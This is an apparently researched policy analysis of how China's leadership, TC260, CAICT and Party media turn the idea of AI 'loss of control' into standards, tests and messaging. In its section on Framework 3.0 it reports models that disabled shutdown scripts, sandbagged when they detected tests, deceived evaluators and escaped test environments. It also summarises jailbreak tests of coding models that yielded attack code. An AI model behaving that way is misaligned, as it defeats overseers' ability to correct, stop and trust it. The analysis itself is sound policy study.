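| Dangers named | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Technology out of control, breaches of ethics, abuse of data | "Inherent and secondary risks", abuse, malicious use, loss of control |
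| Systems to build | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | The same three | The same three, with laws and regulations placed first |
| Stated aim | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | Industries that have room to grow and are well managed | AI that is "always under human control" |

The July speech reuses most of one long sentence from April 2025, but splits it between two places. In April Xi told officials to write the rules and build the three systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In July he put the rules in a paragraph on what China already does. The list of laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules is identical in Chinese, but "speed up the formulation" has become "continuously improving". He presented the rules to foreigners as steadily improving, fifteen months after telling his own officials to write them faster.

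His advice to all countries combined the three systems, which came from a domestic work order, with the demand for human control, which came from the 2023 diplomatic initiative. An official can now describe a monitoring centre as a way of keeping AI under human control, whereas in April it would have served only the older, vaguer goal of "controllable" AI.

Xi mentioned loss of control in the full text of his January 2026 speech, when discussing new technologies in general, and again in July 2026, when discussing AI. The Third Plenum decision, the April 2025 readout, Article 20 and the recommendations for the five-year plan mention only safety, risk or governance. Xi doesn't describe in either speech how control might be lost. Arcesati thinks the July phrase probably means AI systems that misbehave. She says "inherent" risks could refer to flaws in a model's design, but she doubts the speech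 shows that the leadership worries about alignment the way Western researchers do.

### The words around the warning

Xi put human control second among his four points in July, whereas risk came in the fifth of six paragraphs in the April 2025 readout. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in the same DigiChina forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly with other governance topics. She adds that Xi gave AI safety more attention at a national science conference a few days before his July remarks, and sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift".

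Xi still put growth first, opening with a call for countries to encourage open source and spread AI through every industry. He also said that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In 2017 the State Council had set the same figure as its 2030 target for the core AI industry. If the two categories match, China reached that target about four years early, which gives Xi little reason to slow the industry down.

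Xi's support for open source is hard to reconcile with constant human control, because once a company releases a model's weights, others can copy and modify them, and the company can't take them back. Xi didn't say how the two fit together. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, notes speculation that Chinese companies would stop releasing their best models because training costs keep rising and more capable models are riskier to publish. She takes Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to give up open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

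Right after the sentence on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but he was obviously referring to American limits on chip sales to China. Chinese ministers have since made broad security claims of their own. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls followed a month later.

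The official English text also makes Xi sound more cautious than the Chinese does. In Chinese, he said that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重). The English says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight given to development. In the next clause, "safe, reliable and controllable" is translated as "safe, secure and controllable". Foreign readers could read the passage as putting safety first, while Chinese officials would recognise a familiar instruction to pursue both.

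### How the wording may have reached Xi

At each study session, the Politburo hears at least one outside expert, discusses the lecture and then listens to Xi. The readouts include the expert's name but not the lecture. Gao Wen spoke in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke in April 2025. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT spoke at the session on future industries in January 2026.

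Gao and Zheng have both warned in public about losing control of AI, Gao in his 2021 paper and Zheng at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng spoke there of the danger from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He had addressed the Politburo three months earlier, but it is not known whether he gave the same warning. The Politburo may have invited him for his standing in the field, and he may have come to hold this view only after the session.

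Other advice takes longer to have an effect. Academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies on AI, and Sheehan judges that senior scientists have more influence on policy than their American peers, who compete with technology executives. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of work by "policy entrepreneurs" and says the first concerns about AI risk came from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

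Regulators also described a loss-of-control scenario in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, sixteen months before Xi used the term publicly in his January 2026 speech. His speechwriters could have taken it from the framework, from an adviser or from the debate abroad, and the timing fits all three.

Some Chinese scientists mean something less extreme by "loss of control" than others do. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, who said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that engineers can't reliably steer neural networks, and he worried more about deepfake fraud than about superintelligence. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who wrote the 2021 paper with Gao, has a more dramatic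 future in mind. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, though he later said that building stronger defences was the better answer. Officials who hear the term from both men may take it to mean two quite different problems.

The Party can also influence the scientists. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, along a 45-degree line. This is close to the Party's formula of equal weight for development and safety. He may have reached the idea as an engineer, or he may have found it useful to make his case in language the leadership already approves. Logogram cautions that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message because they are told to, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has no settled position.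 Their warnings from before 2024 are therefore better evidence of what they think than their statements since Xi took up the subject.

Some official advisers have been less alarmed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Lu attributes the later change more to events than to advisers. She writes that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing had a problem of its own to manage and foreign audiences it wanted to reassure. Her explanation fits the timing at least as well as the one based on the lectures, and both could be true.

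### Where the AI law stands

Nothing in these texts requires a company that trains a powerful model to test whether people can shut it down. A comprehensive AI law could change this, but the government has become less definite about passing one.

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. According to a commentary by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, reported by Geopolitechs, the 2025 plan replaced it with a broader promise to advance legislation for AI's sound development. The National People's Congress kept AI legislation in its own work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared at the time of The Legal 500's report.

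Zhang denies that the effort has stalled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argues that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that AI requires changes to many laws, including the road traffic law. She knows the process well as the lead author of an expert draft, but she also has an interest in describing it as still active. By April 2026 she was presenting the lack of a single law as a strength. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) wrote that Chinese regulators step in quickly when applications begin to cause "tangible social concerns".

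That method worked reasonably well for delivery apps and deepfakes, where the harm was visible and officials could correct it afterwards. It is less suited to loss of control, because if the first serious case could do very great harm, regulators would want the rules in place beforehand.

Legal scholars have meanwhile continued to draft proposals. In 2025 one expert group added whistleblower protection to its draft and widened the scope of ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. Whistleblower protection would matter for dangers that begin inside a laboratory, which the 2023 rules on public services don't cover. In April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University became the third group to publish a proposal, called an "AI Basic Law", AI Safety in China reported. Concordia AI (2026) also covered expert drafts in its October newsletter. None of these proposals has legal force.

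Officials still say that legislation is coming. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in the summer of 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader law, according to the Reuters report. Research comes before drafting, so his statement commits the government to little. In November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning ministry repeated the promise to speed up.

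The CAC has used the term without waiting for a law. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and listed "operational loss of control" among the agents' security risks. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The public could not read Xi's January speech until June, but CAC officials may have read it earlier, so the guidelines could be a response to Xi or a continuation of the regulator's own work since 2024.

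## How do standards bodies turn leaders' phrases into requirements?

In its May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the CAC warned of "operational loss of control". To act on the warning, a developer needs to know what counts as losing control, how to test for it and what result is good enough. In China, TC260 usually handles such questions.

### Who writes the standards

The Standardization Administration, which approves national standards, formed TC260 (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024). The CAC guides the committee's work on AI, and the committee's secretariat is based at an institute under the industry ministry, MIIT. Two regulators that often compete therefore both influence what the committee publishes.

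Experts from state institutes and companies do most of the drafting. In January 2026 the secretariat published a draft guide to the secure use of AI applications. The organisations it credits include a technical centre of the CAC, the national computer emergency response centre, the information centres of the health and education ministries, and two of the largest state banks. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Kuaishou and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) also took part. Helping to write the rules for their own products gives companies a chance to soften them, but the CAC would struggle without the companies' help, as its early meetings about the algorithm registry showed.

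Leaders' phrases tend to appear at the front of standards documents. In a national guide to AI industry standards, which CSET translated, officials told standards writers to "coordinate high-quality development and high-level security" and made seizing development opportunities the goal. Nobody could test a product against that sentence. Testable requirements come later in the documents, and some of the leaders' phrases are never turned into requirements.

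In the normal process for a national standard, someone proposes a project and the Standardization Administration decides whether to accept it. A working group writes a draft, which the committee publishes for comment. After revisions, the committee's members review the text and vote on it. If they approve it, the Standardization Administration gives the standard a number and publishes it with the date it takes effect.

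The basic security standard for generative AI began as a less formal technical document, TC260-003, which TC260 published in February 2024. TC260 released a draft national standard that May. The final text, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Companies therefore had a version to work from about twenty months before the national standard applied.

Other texts skip most of these stages. The secretariat issues "practice guides" in its own name, so it can respond to a new problem fairly quickly. These guides publicise existing standards and give practical advice. Some drafts begin outside the committee. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies can bring security vendors and their customers together to write association standards, some of which may later become national standards (report carried by CNR,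 *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

The filing process gives this voluntary standard its force. The Interim Measures require only "effective measures" from providers, but the standard sets numbers that an official reviewing a filing can compare with the company's assessment. The company could argue that its own method is better, but it would have to persuade an official who gains nothing by agreeing, while its product stays off the market. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* lists filing and content compliance among the practical issues that still occupy most of the Chinese industry's attention.

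### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. Five are commercial wrongs such as copying protected work or leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for specialised services such as medical advice.

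The drafters attached all 31 risks to training data or to a model's output, although a couple of the commercial ones are closer to business conduct. None is a frontier risk. A question about making a nerve agent could appear in a test under terrorism or the catch-all entry for illegal content, but no entry requires a company to check whether its model could help someone make one. Concordia AI noted that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards kept the drafts' focus on current harms.

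TC260-003, the document from which TC260 developed the national standard, requires a company to have at least 2,000 general test questions, at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. The company then draws random samples from these questions. The table applies the document's thresholds to a hypothetical chatbot trained on ten million documents.

| Check | Smallest sample | Threshold | The chatbot's score | Result |
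|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,870 (96.8%) | Pass |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all items | At least 98% acceptable | 985,000 of 1,000,000 (98.5%) | Pass |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 938 (93.8%) | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 281 (93.7%) | Fail |
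| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 9 (3.0%) | Pass |

The chatbot needed 285 refusals and had four too few. Suppose its developers tighten the filter. The chatbot now refuses 291 of the questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 19 of those it should answer, which is over the limit of 15. They loosen the filter a little, and the chatbot passes, with 287 correct refusals and 13 incorrect ones. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass simply by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

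Three hundred questions is a small sample, so a chatbot that would refuse only 93% of all such questions still has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching 95% in one sample. If its makers drew five samples and reported the best, their chance would be about 40%. Outside checks make such selective reporting harder. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft TC260's latest Framework, told state television that the system combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, CNR reported.

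A model can pass the test honestly and still give 15 forbidden answers in 300. That 5% failure rate may be tolerable for insults or a garbled account of a historical event, since each does limited harm and the company can correct it. It would make much less sense for working instructions for a pathogen, where a single answer could be too many. For loss of control, perhaps no list of questions would reveal the danger, because a model could behave well in the test and badly afterwards. TC260 would therefore need a different kind of test, since adding a thirty-second risk to its list of risks wouldn't do much.

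### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 covers the wider dangers in its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It released Version 1.0 in September 2024 to implement Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. AI Safety in China judged that this version already gave frontier risks "substantial treatment".

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework a year later. It kept the same structure but divided risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) finds growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models, but finds its proposed remedy unsatisfying. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (James Zhang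 and colleagues, 2025) notes that TC260 recognised both weapons misuse and loss of control as routes to catastrophe.

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Risks inherent in the technology; risks in its use | Adds secondary risks, such as those to jobs and ethics | The same three, with separate headings for agents, AI in robots, and cyberattacks |
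| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | Cites models that resisted shutdown, deceived testers or broke out of test environments; warns of self-improvement |
| Misuse for weapons | Extremists might gain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Keeps the concern and calls for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks | Repeats the call for shared guidelines; deals at length with cyberattacks |
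| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Warns of abuse of open models | Others can remove the safeguards, and no single update can repair every copy |
| Duties suggested for developers | Protect training data; test models regularly | Match safeguards to the grade of risk | Build safety in at every stage, up to withdrawal; limit what agents may do |

In the first version of its framework, TC260 said it "could not rule out" a future loss of control, according to NDTV. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists behaviour of this kind among the flaws of existing models. It warns that, to complete a task, a model may take system privileges without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

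A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after users told them to shut down. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. This last example fits the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the CAC official Wang Lihong had urged vigilance about the same danger two weeks before the release.

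These examples are second-hand, and researchers set up some tests of this kind to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the change helps standards writers, who can fairly easily write a test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command but can't write one for an AI that might one day become self-aware.

In the preface, TC260 goes further and says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. The committee asks whether AI's speed and direction could go beyond what people can foresee and control, but says only that this calls for attention and vigilance.

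The committee's most practical additions concern agents. Appendix 2, on managing their risks, takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. An opinion piece on the Korean news site OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares the appendix to a personnel system. An organisation takes steps that an auditor could check: it gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requires a person to approve high-risk actions, and withdraws an agent's credentials when retiring it.

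TC260 also criticizes both open and closed models. It says that users of an open model may remove or weaken its safeguards, and that a closed model's safeguards can't easily be audited by outsiders or adjusted by users. Both criticisms are accurate, though Chinese companies that publish their weights have reason to welcome the second, since most of the leading American models are closed.

TC260's inherent risks include chip flaws, software backdoors, and the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The last of these has little to do with how AI behaves, and engineers can't fix it.

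### A phrase that travelled both ways

TC260 made "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) part of a governance principle in September 2025, and Xi used the same four characters in a speech in July 2026. Two months later, in version 3.0, the committee added a sentence to the principle that closely follows one of Xi's. Both texts list laws and regulations first, then Xi's three systems, then misuse and human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that warns about superintelligent AI, quotes Xi's sentence.

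The committee used the short phrase before Xi did, whether or not he got it from there, and later adopted his longer formula. Technical bodies, then, sometimes use a phrase before the leadership does. Borrowing Xi's sentence also helps the committee, because a ministry that dislikes a future test of human control will find it harder to attack a principle in his words.

How much the principle meant in 2025 depends partly on who was explaining it. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in governance. He said the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control and protecting humanity's long-term survival. His laboratory does safety research, which gives him an interest in a strong reading of the principle, although the CAC chose to publish his commentary.

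Matt Sheehan takes a more cautious view in the ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He says these risks have risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials "haven't made up their mind" about them. Version 3.0 partly supports him, since TC260 lists threats to human survival among those that call for timely action but calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the same chapter.

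Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told state television that regulators may use the Framework as a benchmark (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). They may not yet be able to. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told the same broadcaster that routine professional testing was still urgently needed for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Engineers have studied all three problems for years, so if regular tests for them are still missing, tests for loss of control are probably further away.

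### A plan for emergencies

Xi's call for "emergency response" in April 2025 led to a usable document more quickly. Five months later, on 22 September, TC260 published a guide to responding to AI security incidents, which sorts them by type and grades them by severity. AI Safety in China says the guide lays procedural and institutional foundations but mentions frontier risks only briefly.

Grading incidents in advance is useful because a company in the middle of a crisis is badly placed to decide how serious it is and whom to tell. An inspector can also ask to see the company's plan. But this kind of planning works only for some emergencies. If a chatbot starts producing banned text, its provider can take it offline within minutes. That does not help if an agent has copied itself to someone else's servers, or if thousands of people have already downloaded the faulty model.

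Zhang and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic emergencies. They set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage, which they say matches the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan. One of their two scenarios is an AI that evades its creators, acquires resources and replicates itself. TC260 had described almost the same scenario in its Framework, but its emergency guide, published a week after version 2.0, deals mostly with smaller, more familiar incidents.

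### What CAICT measures

The industry ministry has its own testing organisation, CAICT, the think tank whose head addressed the Politburo in January 2026. CAICT helps write national standards, evaluates models and organises companies' safety commitments. Its test results don't take a product off the market, but they give regulators evidence about particular models, which the Framework lacks.

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report with its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. When non-experts asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

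The models refused fewer than 40% of requests when CAICT used more advanced prompt attacks, far below the 95% refusal rate that TC260 asks of public chatbots for forbidden questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CAICT was actively trying to defeat the models' defences and a chatbot company can add filters that a downloaded model doesn't have. Even so, developers in 2025 had a numerical target for subversion and discrimination but no equivalent for attack code.

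In the same report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. It set priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It rated data leaks by chatbots in certain industries as medium, with fairly low severity but high likelihood and mature technology. It rated loss of control of artificial general intelligence very high on severity but low on the other two factors. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

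This is consistent with the high-risk ratings. Criminals can already use attack code from a coding model, whereas CAICT thought only a much more capable system could cause a loss of control. A weakness of the method is that it treats immature technology as a reason to wait and relies on an estimate of likelihood that can quickly become outdated. Ten months later, TC260 was citing models that had resisted shutdown and broken out of tests.

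CAICT's report also omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Concordia AI found surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed them. The report acknowledges that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones mostly test compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT soon began to narrow the difference. According to AI Safety in China, it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026, adding tests of deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields to the existing tests of content and resistance to attack. The release came less than three months after the report and eleven days after Xi's speech on future industries, too soon for the speech to have prompted the work. CAICT's engineers had probably been preparing the tests while their colleagues ranked the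 risk as a low priority.

### From human control to a stop button

"Core socialist values" is the leaders' phrase that has been most fully turned into a test. The Interim Measures made upholding these values a duty, TC260 divided that duty into eight named risks, and a company must now show a refusal rate before it can launch. It helped the drafters that censors had long experience of deciding which content was forbidden, reviewers can judge an answer by reading it, and the CAC already had an approval process to which the test could be added.

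Loss of control has none of these, except perhaps for agents, where officials have made the most progress. TC260 published a 90-page report on 11 security threats to agents, grouped under perception, planning, memory and action. AI Safety in China says the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

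The CAC, the planning ministry and MIIT issued the joint guidelines in May 2026, according to The Standard. Under them, users should know what an agent decides on its own, and they should keep the final decision. This is close to Xi's phrase about human control, but specific enough for a designer to use. An agent that spends money without asking the user would conflict with the guidelines.

Developers' duty to get better at handling an agent's improper behaviour is vaguer, since a company can almost always claim to have improved. The guidelines would be easier to enforce if they specified how quickly an agent must stop, whether it must stop mid-task, and who checks compliance.

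The Standard reports that a mandatory national standard on agent safety is being drafted, which could settle these points. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike the chatbot standard, it would be binding without a filing procedure. Its drafters would have to decide how often an agent must obey a stop command to pass. The 95% pass mark used for refusals would let an agent ignore one stop command in twenty.

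## What do Party media add to an official position?

Most provincial officials need to know how seriously the leadership takes AI's risks, but not technical details such as the refusal rate a chatbot must reach. Much of what they know about the leadership's view comes from Party newspapers and journals. Editors repeat a new phrase, print articles that explain it, show its importance by where they place it, and reply to foreign criticism of China.

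Writers in Party media sometimes apply an official phrase to a new subject. On 4 November 2026 an essayist in People's Daily quoted three questions from Xi's July speech in Shanghai, beginning with how people should get along with machines once machines start to think. Xi was speaking at an international conference, mostly about global governance, but the essayist used his questions to introduce a "people's line of defence" for cybersecurity. A local cybersecurity office can now cite the speech to support its own work.

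Scholars write many of the articles that explain official positions. On 26 August 2026 the theory page of People's Daily published *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* by Chen Zhimin (2026), a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai. Five weeks later Study Times, the newspaper of the school that trains senior Party officials, published *How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?* by Yang (2026), another Fudan professor. Yang warned about algorithms that flatter their users and AI agents that collude with each other, and argued that regulators who act only after the harm will struggle with such risks. Both men belong to the same Fudan centre on AI governance, so the two articles reflect one research group's good access to editors rather than separate interest from two Party newspapers.

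### Which outlets carry the most weight

The Party doesn't publish a ranking of its outlets, but the order of the opinion menu on the People's Daily website gives a hint. The menu lists editorials first, then articles by "this paper's commentator", then columns under pen names that regular readers know stand for a team of writers. One pen name, Ren Zhongping, sounds like a shortened form of "important People's Daily commentary". Another, Zhong Sheng, sounds like "voice of China" and appears on pieces about foreign affairs.

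The order below is roughly the one that outside analysts use, although they would argue about the middle of it.

| Kind of text | Whose view it expresses | Main readers | What it can show about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi article under Xi's name | Xi's | Party officials | What he wants; any lower body can cite it |
| People's Daily editorial | The Central Committee's, through its newspaper | All officials | The agreed line on a major occasion |
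| People's Daily "commentator" article | Much the same, less formally | All officials | How to understand a new speech or decision |
| Ren Zhongping, Zhong Sheng and similar columns | The newspaper's senior writers | Officials; foreign governments for Zhong Sheng | The line in more detail, with less authority |
| Minister's signed article in an official journal | The minister's and usually the ministry's | Officials in that field | What one ministry wants |
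| Scholar's article in People's Daily or Study Times | The author's, with the editors' approval | Officials studying a topic | Which arguments the Party allows |
| Global Times editorial | Its editors' | The general public and foreigners | The mood and the favoured rebuttals |

The author's rank can matter more than the journal's. In April 2025, Qiushi published an essay on national security by Chen Yixin, the state security minister. In June 2026, it published Xi's speech on technology getting out of control. Officials would treat Xi's speech as an instruction and Chen's essay as an important minister's contribution.

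Reposting makes the ranking of outlets harder to see. People's Daily owns Global Times, a more combative tabloid, and often republishes the tabloid's articles on its own website. In September 2026 the website reposted Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) and credited the tabloid under the headline. A reader who looked only at the web address could mistake the article for the view of People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper. The same week, Beijing Daily reposted a Global Times commentary on its app the day it came out. These texts appeared in several places, but each came from only one newsroom.

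### How study materials enlarged one clause in 2024

After a plenum, the Party gives officials explanatory material to study along with the decision. The July 2024 decision had only one clause on AI safety oversight, so this material mattered more than usual.

The official explainer kept to concerns from 2017, such as jobs and privacy, but the People's Daily op-ed that followed was about large models. In Sheehan's translation, the op-ed called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for better technology to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

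*Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (The Economist, 2024) described a third text, a study guide for Party cadres that Xi himself was said to have edited. The guide told officials to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety. It linked AI to the fate of all humanity and called for regulation before harm occurs.

Sheehan also told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the vocabulary had changed. Some of the explanatory documents placed AI safety under large-scale industrial safety, or used terms that had previously referred to large industrial accidents. An official who has dealt with mine explosions would associate such terms with inspections, managers who answer for failures and investigations afterwards, and would be unlikely to connect them with deleting posts. Sheehan added that "AI safety", as these documents used the term, would not cover deepfakes.

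The study materials gave officials more detail than the clause did about which systems to worry about and when to act, but a province's response could still depend on which text it followed. For example, it could pay to retrain displaced workers if it relied on the explainer, or fund a laboratory for testing models if it relied on the op-ed.

The guide is probably better evidence than the op-ed of what the leadership meant, because the Party prepared the guide for officials to study with the decision. Newspaper editors may print an op-ed mainly because they find its argument useful. Sheehan called the overall picture mixed.

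Within two months of the decision, TC260 published the first version of its Framework, which included a scenario in which AI escapes human control. The committee had almost certainly started drafting before the op-ed appeared, so if the op-ed might have led a reader to expect the Framework, that may be because both documents reflected a discussion already under way.

### Several voices in September 2026

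On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, prevent the theft of model weights, and crack down on "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's. He believed these steps could widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. He accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

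The next day, Chen Yixin's article on AI appeared on the social media account of China Cyberspace. The CAC manages this magazine, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Its likely readers are internet regulators and the companies they regulate.

In the first part of the article, Chen asked readers to study eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI, from its strategic importance to the values it should serve (translated in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). This is normal for a minister and shows little about Chen's own priorities, which are clearer in the six risks that follow.

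He put political security first. To show how far AI had spread, he said that Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026, according to the excerpts on the Chinese finance site JRJ. He then warned that "hostile forces" were using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply, which he said directly threatened China's political system and ideology. In a New York Times report that Infobae carried in Spanish, *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of a fake video of Xi announcing something he never said, which could spread fast enough to cause chaos.

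Chen's second risk was cyberattacks, where he named the American models Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. The third risk was spying and leaks, including leaks by Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign chatbots. The fourth was that countries with a lead in AI would use export controls, standards and closed models to hold others back. The fifth was damage to social governance from opaque algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind the technology, and the sixth was changes in warfare.

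Chen's six risks don't include loss of control, although Xi had named it in July. AFP also noted that Chen didn't mention existential risk or slowing down. This may be because his ministry, the Ministry of State Security, catches spies and protects the Party's hold on power, and the first three risks are close to that daily work. His proposals would also give security officials more to do. They include stronger Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety and regular guides to risk prevention, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*.

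Chen's reason for publishing in another regulator's magazine is less obvious. He may have wanted a larger role in the CAC's field, or the CAC may have welcomed a powerful minister's support for controlling content. The CAC also had concerns beyond content. A day later, TC260 released version 3.0 of the Framework, which, as Martin notes, identifies loss of control as a core risk. Someone who read only the magazine would have a different idea of the regulator's main worry than someone who read only the Framework.

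The Foreign Ministry was addressing foreigners when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, took a question from a Reuters reporter at a press conference on 14 September. The reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Guo replied that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」*. He did not say whether Amodei was right about the technology's dangers.

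Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Yet its Chinese commentary accepted that rapid progress in AI had brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and that all of humanity faced these problems together, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*. Global Times objected to the measures against China, saying that excluding China would itself increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in English in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. It thus used loss of control, a risk Chen left off his list, as an argument for including China.

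In its news report, Global Times added an argument about motives from Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu said technology companies gain from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure, which raises barriers to competitors and increases the companies' value. This is a fair reason to check AI companies' claims about danger, but it can't show that the danger is unreal. Chinese companies also gain when someone dismisses a proposal to restrict them.

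China Daily, which writes in English for foreign readers, said Amodei and his supporters wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. But it also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and pointed to their planned dialogue on AI safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

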